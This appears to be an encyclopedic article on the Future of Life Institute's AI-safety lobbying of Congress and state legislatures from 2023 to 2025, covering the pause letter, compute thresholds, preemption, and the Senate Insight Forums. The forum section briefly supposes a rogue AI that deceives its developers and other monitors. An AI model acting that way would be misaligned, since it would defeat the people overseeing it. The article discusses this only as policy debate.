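# Future of Life Institute Advocacy in the US Congress and State Legislatures, 2023 to 2025

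## Background: the Future of Life Institute and how AI law is made in the United States

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has pressed Congress and state legislatures for safety rules on the most capable AI models, and it has fought federal attempts to override state AI rules.

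### The organization

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. All five still sit on the board. Volunteers ran the group at first, and Krakovna coordinated them, according to FLI's *About us* page. Elon Musk gave the seed money for its early grants to AI safety researchers, and a cryptocurrency gift in 2021 left it with an endowment.

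FLI is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so it may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support candidates for office. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22 staff and spending of $17.4 million, including $5.3 million for policy research, outreach and advocacy and $8.4 million for grantmaking. Spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities, according to FLI's audited *Financial Statements*. By July 2026 FLI's *Our people* page listed 38 staff, 20 of them in policy. Several of those 20 work on Europe, the United Nations or military AI, so the US lobbying team is considerably smaller. It includes a head of US policy, a chief government affairs officer and a chief state affairs officer.

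FLI has described itself as the world's "oldest and largest AI think tank", but the claim to be the oldest is hard to defend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley dates from 2000, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 (and closed in 2024), and Tallinn helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. All three were concerned with catastrophic risk from AI and mainly did research. FLI also funded research, but it put far more effort into campaigning, with open letters, short films against autonomous weapons, and advocacy at the United Nations and in Brussels.

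### The pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published the open letter it is best known for, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market.

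The letter also contained a legislative program, which got much less attention. The signers wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The letter briefly stated much of what FLI later took to Congress, and a first policy paper followed in April.

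FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Both signed it, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signers at launch, and the letter's page now shows 31,810. Some early signatures were false because people shared the letter on social media before FLI had a working way to check them. The genuine signers did not all want the same thing. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, said the letter wasn't perfect but had the right spirit.

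Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper that FLI cited in the letter, objected that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Fortune pointed out that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify a pause.

No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this to correct a claim in an earlier draft of the letter, not to accept its terms. When the six months ran out, FLI collected statements from signers in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). Aguirre accused the companies of "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. Marcus complained that there had been plenty of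 talk and photo opportunities but that "No new laws have passed."

### Training compute as a legal threshold

Any rule based on the letter had to define "more powerful than GPT-4". Within days, FLI argued in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that most researchers consider the total computation used in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and the state capitals also chose training computation as their measure.

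Training a model means repeatedly adjusting an enormous set of numbers, its parameters, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. People often confuse this total with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full speed of 312 trillion per second. Their figure implies that a run of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) would occupy about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 4,000 for three months. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips seldom work at full speed.

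Two figures recur in the laws and bills:

| Threshold | Where it comes from | What follows for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, in force | Model presumed to pose "systemic risk"; duties to evaluate it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure it |
| 10^26 FLOP | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked | Duty to notify the government, secure the model and share safety test results |

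The tenfold gap between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one of 10^26 greatly affects how many models are covered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts GPT-4 at roughly 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but only about a fifth of the American one. Its list of models above 10^25, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 entries. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The frontier-model bills in California and New York used the higher figure, and in July 2025 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as a standard for extra scrutiny.

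Compute appeals to legislators mostly because it is convenient. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it afterwards at little expense, while the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Compute also rises with cost. Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold exempts universities and small startups. Compute is also loosely related to ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts data, and better prediction tends to bring better performance on other tasks.

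A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, but it can also miss capable ones. The compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so more models cross a given threshold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Developers are also finding ways to improve models with less training compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. A company can also let a smaller model use more computation on each answer, which doesn't count toward the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among several ways to build a frontier-level model while staying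 under the threshold. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to revise the threshold to keep up.

Measurement is another weakness, because companies often publish too little for outsiders to work out the total. Epoch AI then has to infer it from test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Regulators also have no independent technical means of checking what companies report.

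Heim and Koessler still defend compute thresholds, but as a first filter. They think compute should determine which models regulators look at, and tests of the model itself should determine what the developer must then do. That is a fairly modest role for thresholds, and many of the later disputes over state bills concern laws that used them for more than filtering.

### Congress

When FLI published its letter, Congress had passed no general AI safety statute. Ordinary law on consumer protection, discrimination and defective products applied to AI companies, but no federal law required a developer to test a powerful model, report on it or get permission before releasing it. The main AI statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, coordinated federal research. A president can fill some of the gap by executive order, as Biden did, but the next president can revoke the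 order without Congress, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

A member of Congress introduces a bill, and the chamber's leadership sends it to the committee that handles the subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings, at which invited witnesses testify, and whether the committee will vote on the bill. Most bills never get a committee vote. To pass, a bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, the support of 60 of the 100 senators, the number needed to end debate in the Senate. Both chambers must agree on identical wording. The president can then veto the bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Advocacy groups try to influence this process by supplying members and their staff with witnesses, draft language and arguments, and by pressing them to act.

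Few bills pass this way, so supporters of a measure look for a faster route. One is reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills that lets the Senate act by simple majority. The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what these bills can contain. Any senator may object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. If the chair sustains the objection, keeping the provision takes 60 votes. A plain ban or safety rule would fail this test, so its sponsors have to tie it to money, for instance by making it a condition of a federal grant. They then have to persuade the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such objections, that the effect on the budget is more than incidental.

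The other vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the armed forces. Congress treats it as a must-pass bill and has passed it every year for more than six decades, so members routinely try to attach unrelated measures to it. The 2020 AI research law passed this way. Party leaders and senior members of the armed services committees settle much of the final text in private, so a few people can add or block a provision, and opponents may have only days to find out and respond.

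### The states

A state can pass laws faster than Congress. California and New York, the two states that matter most here, have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, so a bill that wins a majority in both houses goes to the governor, who signs or vetoes it. This gives the governor a lot of power. California's legislature can override a veto with two thirds of each house but has not done so in more than forty years, and the frontier-model bill SB 1047 failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

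State laws can also have effects beyond the state's borders. Several of the leading AI companies are based in California, nearly all of them have customers there, and a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Californians. Without a federal statute, a California safety rule could therefore act as a national one. FLI and its allies saw this as an opportunity, while much of the industry worried about facing fifty different sets of rules and asked Congress to intervene.

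### Federal preemption

Congress can override state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Federal law displaces state law when the two conflict, which lawyers call preemption. In *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a statute has a clause overriding state law. It is implied when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, when nobody could obey both sets of rules, or when the state's rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court has often said that it will not assume Congress meant to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but it has applied that presumption unevenly, so the wording of the clause matters a great deal.

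The general arguments over federal preemption are much older than AI. Supporters want one national rule and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, think state government is more directly accountable to citizens, and look to state courts to compensate people whom federal rules do not cover.

In 2007, New York passed a Passenger Bill of Rights after airlines had kept passengers on grounded planes at Kennedy Airport for up to ten hours without food or water. The law required airlines to provide food, water, clean toilets and fresh air during long ground delays. The airlines' trade association sued, arguing that "a patchwork of laws by states and localities" would be impractical and bad for consumers, as JURIST reported in *Federal appeals court strikes down New York airline passenger rights law* (2008). AI companies now object to state laws in almost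 the same words.

The airlines won in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, which held that the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted the state's requirements. That act bars states from making laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and the judges counted providing water on a stranded plane as a service. They thought the New York law laudable, according to the Associated Press report *Court overturns Air Passenger Rights Law*, but held that only the federal government could enact such a rule. No federal rule existed in 2008. The Department of Transportation issued one on long tarmac delays at the end of 2009, and until then passengers had neither state nor federal protection.

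## 2023: from the pause letter to the Senate AI Insight Forum

FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a policy paper with seven recommendations for governments, on April 12, 2023, three weeks after the pause letter. The letter was mainly a request to companies, but FLI wanted governments to act on the paper whether or not the laboratories paused. Most of what FLI later asked Congress to do came from these recommendations.

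### The recommendations of April 2023

FLI wanted mandatory AI audits because the main federal guidance on AI risk, a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was voluntary. A company could also follow the framework and still "accept" the risks it created for everyone else. FLI modeled the audits on the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act. Accredited outside auditors would test a model for unethical behavior and possible use in weapons, among other things. They would certify it for release only if the developer could show that it had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained. The rule would cover general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, and models for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. FLI set no numerical threshold, so read literally, the rule would require a certificate even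 for a small general-purpose model.

A company would also have to complete a risk assessment before training, and could not get access to large amounts of specialized computing power until it had. To enforce this, chip suppliers and cloud companies would verify their customers' identities, governments would monitor data centers, and firmware in the chips would alert regulators to an unauthorized training run. The firmware idea drew on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard, and nobody had built such a system at scale. FLI pointed out that existing US export licenses covered chips going to certain countries but not chips accumulating inside the United States, and that Chinese companies had got around the controls by renting computing power from cloud providers.

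FLI adopted a blueprint for a national AI agency that the economist Anton Korinek had written for the Brookings Institution. The agency would decide which systems were advanced enough to need supervision, order assessments of their effects, audit companies, and act on the risks it found. It would also publish general lessons for consumers and other developers. FLI added a duty to record AI safety incidents, such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

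The liability proposal was the most severe for developers. FLI wanted strict liability for general-purpose systems and for systems likely to perform critical functions, meaning developers would be legally responsible for harm even if they had not been careless. If a developer had authorized another company to deploy its system, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could recover the full amount from either. FLI's reasoning was slightly muddled, because it wrote that liability should impose a cost for failing to exercise the necessary diligence. That describes negligence law, while strict liability also applies to developers who were diligent.

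After Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in March, FLI responded by proposing that developers be required to watermark the models themselves. A developer would either insert identifying information into a model's parameters or train it to respond in a recognizable way to particular inputs. The developer could then prove where a stolen copy came from and sue the leaker. Such a watermark may deter leaks, but it can't remove copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

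FLI also asked for much more public money for technical safety research. It contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimated 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide, though it acknowledged that the number of researchers was probably a lower bound. It said that if governments built national AI laboratories, the laboratories should devote at least a quarter of their resources to safety.

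In its remaining recommendation, FLI called for technical standards for showing whether content was synthetic, laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots, and disclosure when a system favors its owner's interests over the user's, for instance by steering a traveler toward a particular airline. A financial adviser or lawyer who relied on AI would have to show that the system met duties of loyalty and care comparable to a human professional's.

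The proposals varied widely in difficulty. California's bot disclosure law had been in effect since 2019, while reporting firmware would have required the whole chip supply chain to cooperate. FLI conceded that governments might not be able to carry out all the proposals within a six-month pause.

### The July hearing

On July 25, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, put out a statement the same day. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’* (2023), he listed five elements of effective oversight:

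- legal and technical means for the federal government to impose an immediate pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4
- registration of large groups of computational resources
- a rigorous process for auditing risks and biases
- licenses for the deployment of powerful systems, which developers would get only by proving that the systems were safe, secure and ethical
- red lines for risks that are intolerable under any circumstances

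Aguirre also asked for safety research funding. The April paper had not recommended a legal power to stop training, although the pause letter had said governments should step in if companies would not stop. Aguirre now put that power first. He asked for government approval instead of the certificates from accredited auditors that the April paper had relied on, and he left out liability. He overstated his support when he wrote that "the world's leading experts agree" on a pause, since Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known researchers in the field, had publicly opposed one in April.

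The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of the hearing, lists three witnesses: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Aguirre was not among them, and the only additional submission listed is a newspaper article from Senator Josh Hawley, so FLI's statement was a press release about the hearing rather than part of it.

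Even so, speakers at the hearing supported much of FLI's program. Amodei said that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release. Bengio asked for licenses and independent audits, and Russell supported third-party testing, licensing and a national agency. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, had already named licensing and outside audits among the rules he hoped to write, and said he had concluded that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency. None of them asked in their opening remarks for a power to pause development. It is unclear how much of this agreement FLI produced. It had consulted Bengio and Russell on the pause letter, and either side could have influenced the other.

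FLI's officers do not appear to have testified at any formal congressional hearing from 2023 to 2025. According to the official record, none testified at the July 25, 2023 hearing, but Congress held dozens of other hearings on AI in those years, so the broader claim is less certain. The closest FLI is known to have come was a seat at one of the Senate's closed forums in autumn 2023.

### The Insight Forums

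Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought the usual committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast. He convened nine AI Insight Forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023, with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, reported that more than 150 experts took part. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the opening forum with union and civil rights leaders, and more than 65 senators came to listen. Later forums dealt with narrower subjects such as elections, copyright and national security and drew far fewer senators.

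Witnesses at the July hearing testified under oath, so they could be prosecuted for perjury if they lied. Senators questioned them in public, and the government printed a transcript. Schumer's forums were closed to the public and had no published transcript. Participants submitted written statements, which his office posted online, and then joined a discussion that the senators moderated. Outsiders can therefore read what participants proposed, but can learn how anyone responded only from the organizers' summaries and the attendees' recollections.

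Miller (2023), whose *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* drew partly on interviews with people in the room, noted that the private format let participants speak more freely than at a hearing. The format also drew heavy criticism. Senators could not ask questions at the opening forum, and Elizabeth Warren called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law.

At that opening forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. They disagreed about what the role should be, including over a proposal from Blumenthal and Hawley for a federal agency that would license some AI systems, according to Roll Call (2023). FLI favored licensing, so the agreement that government had a role did not amount to support for FLI's position.

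Max Tegmark, FLI's president, was one of 21 participants in the October 24 forum, a three-hour session on innovation. The others included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr, the chief executives of Stripe and Cohere, the president of the NAACP and several academics. About a week earlier, Andreessen had published a manifesto denouncing efforts to regulate technology, as reported in Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023).

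### Tegmark's written statement

The subject of the session probably explains how Tegmark framed his case. In the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that the country could have nearly all the benefits of AI without building its most dangerous forms, and that regulation would protect innovation. He divided AI into three categories:

| Category | Tegmark's definition |
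|---|---|
| Narrow | Designed for a specific task or field |
| Controllable general-purpose | Able to do a wide range of tasks about as well as the brightest people, and possibly better in some fields |
| Uncontrollable | Far beyond human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, and "therefore by definition" beyond human understanding or control |

Tegmark thought that narrow, controllable systems could provide almost every benefit anyone had yet imagined, along with decades of accelerating growth, so society would give up little by refusing to build the uncontrollable systems that the leading companies openly hoped to create. He wrote that the companies called this innovation, but that a more powerful system did not necessarily make life better. He cited social media as a warning, because the recommendation algorithms that companies had built to maximize engagement turned out to favor polarizing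 and sensational material.

Tegmark defined uncontrollable AI in a way that equates far greater ability with loss of control, a link he needed to prove. Many safety researchers are trying to build systems that have this ability and remain under control. Tegmark left this possibility open when he said that government should refuse to license uncontrollable AI "at least until" there were sufficient protocols to keep it in check, which makes little sense if such systems are uncontrollable by definition. He also gave regulators no test for telling, before a training run, whether a very able model would be controllable.

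The claim that society had little need of stronger models has held up poorly, because later models have done scientific work that the models of 2023 could not do. This work doesn't refute his argument outright, since his controllable category leaves room for systems that surpass people in some fields, but it does mean that society would lose more if the limit were set too low.

Tegmark ended with five recommendations.

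A highly capable general-purpose AI system, or a narrow one for a high-risk use such as critical infrastructure, would need an independent audit and a license before deployment. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable before deploying it. Auditors would review the safety and security plans before training, and the risks and expected benefits before release. They would also consider what might happen if the developer published the model's weights (its parameters), because nobody can undo publication. Monitoring would continue after release, as it does for prescription drugs.

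Developers of advanced AI would have to meet security standards strict enough to protect their models from theft. Companies would also have to register when they bought or rented large amounts of computing hardware or conducted large training runs. This registration requirement was milder than FLI's April proposal, which would have made access to the hardware conditional on a risk assessment.

A new central federal authority would regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies. Existing regulators in fields such as finance and health care could handle most narrow systems.

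**Liability.** Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm their systems caused, and Congress would make clear that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act does not protect them. That section shields websites from liability for what other people post, and a developer might argue that a chatbot's answer counts as the user's content because the user wrote the prompt. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a bill to rule out this defense. Tegmark did not repeat FLI's April demand for strict liability.

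**Safety research funding.** Federal money would go to technical safety, to better ways of measuring risk and to countermeasures against misuse.

Tegmark did not repeat Aguirre's proposal for a power to impose an immediate pause. He quoted the pause letter at length but did not ask Congress to enact a pause. He went further than the letter on the standard of safety, which the letter had set only at beyond a reasonable doubt. He wanted government to withhold licenses for uncontrollable AI until it could be "absolutely certain" that the safeguards were sufficient. Regulators of aircraft and medicines, his two examples of successful oversight, do not demand absolute certainty.

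### The Three Mile Island argument

Tegmark's main historical evidence was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that better oversight could probably have prevented the accident, which turned the public against nuclear power and led to "reactionary measures" that made new plants too expensive. The government authorized no new ones for over 30 years. In his view, light regulation had therefore hurt the industry in the long run. FLI's April paper had included a similar argument by Russell about Chernobyl. Russell said he did not want his own field destroyed in the same way.

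Tegmark is right about the authorizations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. But the "near-complete shuttering" of the industry he described did not happen. Utilities finished dozens of reactors they had already started. Between 1979 and 1990, the number of operating reactors in the country rose from about 70 to more than 110, and the nuclear share of its electricity rose from about 11 to 19 percent.

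New orders also collapsed before the accident. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and they later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. High interest rates were especially hard on projects that took a decade to complete. Construction costs had been rising since the late 1960s, partly because regulators kept adding requirements.

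The accident did make matters worse. The NRC stopped issuing licenses for about a year and then required changes to equipment, training and emergency plans, which delayed plants already under construction. On Long Island, a utility completed the Shoreham plant but never ran it commercially, because state and county officials refused to cooperate with the evacuation planning that federal rules required after 1979.

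More awkwardly for Tegmark, nuclear power already had the kind of regulation he wanted for AI. A federal agency licensed every reactor, including the one that melted down, which it had licensed about a year before the accident. He could reply that the oversight was poor, and President Carter's commission on the accident did criticize the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, along with the plant's operator and its supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. After a similar valve failure at an Ohio plant in 1977, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn operators against shutting off the emergency cooling too early, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time. This is good evidence for incident reporting and operator training, but much weaker evidence for licensing.

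A major accident can bring public hostility and hurried, expensive rules, so an industry has reason to want sound rules beforehand. But Tegmark's example does not show that earlier regulation would have kept Americans building reactors, and someone who blames regulation for the high cost of nuclear power could cite the same history against him.

### Ng, Omaar and Bourgon

The eighth forum, on December 6, dealt with catastrophic risk. Tegmark did not attend, but several participants addressed the questions he had raised. Schumer opened by asking each participant for the probability that AI would lead to doom. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

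Andrew Ng, who runs an AI investment fund and taught many of the field's engineers through his online courses, thought government should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compared a model to an electric motor. A large motor can do more damage than a small one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or an armed drone, so it makes sense to regulate devices and weapons rather than horsepower. On this view, compute thresholds are a mistake. Ng preferred stricter rules for risky uses and for products that reach many people.

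Ng and Tegmark would both regulate much of narrow AI according to its use, but they disagreed about whether a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone has made a product from it. The motor is a poor comparison because its maker knows what it can do, whereas FLI had argued in April that general-purpose models acquire abilities their developers do not expect. A developer may also publish a model, or a thief may copy it, before any regulated application exists. Ng's approach is less useful in those cases, although he is right that a model's size alone is a poor predictor of the harm it will do.

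Ng also tried to estimate the risk of extinction. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 1 in 1,000 over a century, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone at less than 1 in 100. Multiplying these gives less than 1 in 10,000,000. This method works only if each probability is estimated as though the earlier steps had already happened. A system that can deceive its own developers might well deceive other monitors too, in which case 1 in 100 is far too low for the second step. Ng presented the calculation as hypothetical and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable.

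He was harsher about motives, writing that large companies exaggerated the danger to get licensing rules that would keep out competitors, and that nonprofits had a financial incentive to "create phantoms" and raise money to fight them. He did not name FLI. The fundraising charge fits FLI less well than it might fit others, since FLI already had a large endowment. The worry about licensing is serious, because established companies can afford audits more easily than new ones can.

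Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (a technology policy think tank) and its Center for Data Innovation, argued in her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) that phrases such as "God-like AI" present a story as fact. She recalled fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought that halting physics research over those fears would have been misguided. Tegmark had used language similar to the phrase she criticized, telling a reporter in October that superintelligence amounted to "playing God".

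The collider comparison leaves out an important difference. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had produced collisions of at least the same energy throughout the Earth's history without harming it, but there is no comparable natural record for superhuman AI. Omaar did not dismiss the risk. She proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to develop tests for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities across the board) and to alert the world if it appeared. Companies would take part voluntarily. That might be enough if AGI arrived gradually and stayed under control, but for anyone who shared Tegmark's fears, the alert would come too late.

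Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went much further than Tegmark. The *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) predicts that human extinction is "the most likely outcome" if developers build smarter-than-human AI before learning how to align it with human interests. Bourgon thought alignment research might take generations, though he said existing systems posed no existential threat.

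Some of Bourgon's domestic proposals resembled Tegmark's, including a federal office that could license frontier development. He also wanted a registry of the location, owner and use of advanced chips. He proposed an international coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to build it until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips out of non-member countries. The coalition would explore confining the most powerful hardware to a small number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

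Bourgon acknowledged that such an agreement would be extraordinarily hard to negotiate, but he addressed a problem that Tegmark had mostly skipped. If only the United States refuses to license superintelligence, companies elsewhere can still build it. Tegmark argued that winning a race to uncontrollable AI would harm the winner too. That gives Americans a reason to stay out of the race, but it does not prevent others from continuing.

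### What Tegmark told the press

After the October session, Tegmark told Time that it was good to see senators having these conversations, but "they need to walk the walk also and actually pass some laws, now." He said that when he tried to bring up what he called the reckless race toward superintelligence, another attendee shut him down. This reminded him of the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and the media refuse to take an approaching comet seriously.

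A report in the Washington Examiner, *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, gives a milder version in which a fellow speaker recommended leaving the subject out of the discussion. Neither outlet named the person. Tegmark told the Examiner that superintelligence could arrive within three years. He thought Congress should follow the example of biotechnology and set up an agency to write safety standards and require companies to prove through audits that their products were safe.

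The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its official summary of the session the following May. The summary records unanimous support for federal AI research spending of $8 billion in 2024, rising to $32 billion by 2026, and suggestions such as avoiding "regulatory roadblocks" that might harm competition. It does not mention superintelligence or licensure. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that the tension over regulation had been "very visible in the room", although she did not think it was insurmountable.

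Tegmark had reason to worry about timing. Klon Kitchen, a technology policy consultant, told Time that ambitious legislation would become much harder to pass as the 2024 presidential election approached, and he expected Congress to settle for "incremental, narrow fixes".

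## 2024: the Senate roadmap and FLI's detailed proposals to Congress

The four senators who had convened the Insight Forums published their conclusions on May 15, 2024. Their 31-page Senate AI Roadmap set out what the chamber's committees should work on but contained no bill. FLI welcomed it and a month later published a 26-page reply describing the laws it thought the committees should write.

### What the senators recommended

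The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was most definite about funding. It wanted emergency appropriations to raise civilian AI spending to $32 billion a year, funding for the new US AI Safety Institute, and passage of the CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to publicly funded computing. It also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law.

The senators were far more tentative about rules for developers. They said committees should consider whether new liability standards were needed. Committees should also agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then work out a policy. They should "develop an analytical framework that specifies what circumstances would warrant" a requirement to test systems before release. A committee that followed this advice would still have to decide whether to have a rule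 at all. In the meantime, the senators encouraged companies not to release systems that fell short of industry standards, which left companies to both write the standards and decide whether to follow them.

Parts of the Roadmap were close to FLI's views. The senators favored a risk regime based on what a system can do, asked committees to study security mechanisms built into AI chips, and suggested a framework for deciding when a system was dangerous enough to classify, as the Energy Department classifies nuclear weapons data.

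Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in the roadmap. Frazier (2024) reported in Lawfare on critics' complaints that few were specific legislative proposals. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who had attended the same October forum as Max Tegmark, told Tech Policy Press that a year of closed-door work had produced something "stripped of our shared values".

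FLI was friendlier to the roadmap. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) applauded the four senators for an "important step toward tangible legislation" and welcomed their recognition of the risks from AGI. He also said the United States was far behind Europe and that more action was needed as soon as possible. OpenAI and Google had both released new models that week.

The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), released on June 17, gave the full objection. FLI accepted that sending work to committees was normal procedure but thought it would take too long, especially with a November election that could change priorities and personnel. FLI also found it inconsistent that the senators, who had formed their group because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, were now asking each committee to look for gaps within its own.

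FLI was right about the delay. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a batch of AI bills that July, but Congress enacted no general rules for AI developers before the session ended, and the Democrats lost the Senate in November. But a bolder Roadmap might not have done any better, because four senators could not bind the committees and a licensing bill would have needed 60 votes. FLI's reply was also not ready to become law. It did not cover penalties for releasing a model without a license, how long a regulator could take to decide, or appeals.

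### Licenses and the burden of proof

FLI agreed with the senators that existing regulators could handle most AI according to its use. But the most advanced general-purpose models are used in schools, hospitals, banks and armies without being specialized for any of these settings, so FLI wanted a separate regime for these models that applied regardless of use.

FLI kept the main parts of Tegmark's October 2023 proposal: licenses, independent audits, monitoring after release, and a burden of proof on the developer. The auditors, employed or accredited by the government, could block a release if they found a significant unresolved risk. Developers could do some assessments of weaker models in-house. Employees, contractors and outsiders who reported unsafe practices would get legal protection against retaliation.

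A developer would also have to prove that its model would bring a net public benefit. This new requirement is the hardest part to apply. A drug company has to show that a drug works for a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no particular use, and its benefits depend on what millions of people do with it. FLI did not explain what evidence would satisfy the regulator.

It was more specific about the regulator. The central authority that Tegmark had proposed would work with other agencies in a "hub and spoke" arrangement like that of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA began as a directorate inside the Department of Homeland Security and later gained more independence. An AI regulator could start the same way inside the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy, which would be quicker than building an agency from nothing. This is sensible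 administrative advice, but CISA mostly advises and coordinates and has little power to compel companies, so it offers few lessons about running a licensing system that can stop a product worth billions of dollars.

### Which models would need a license

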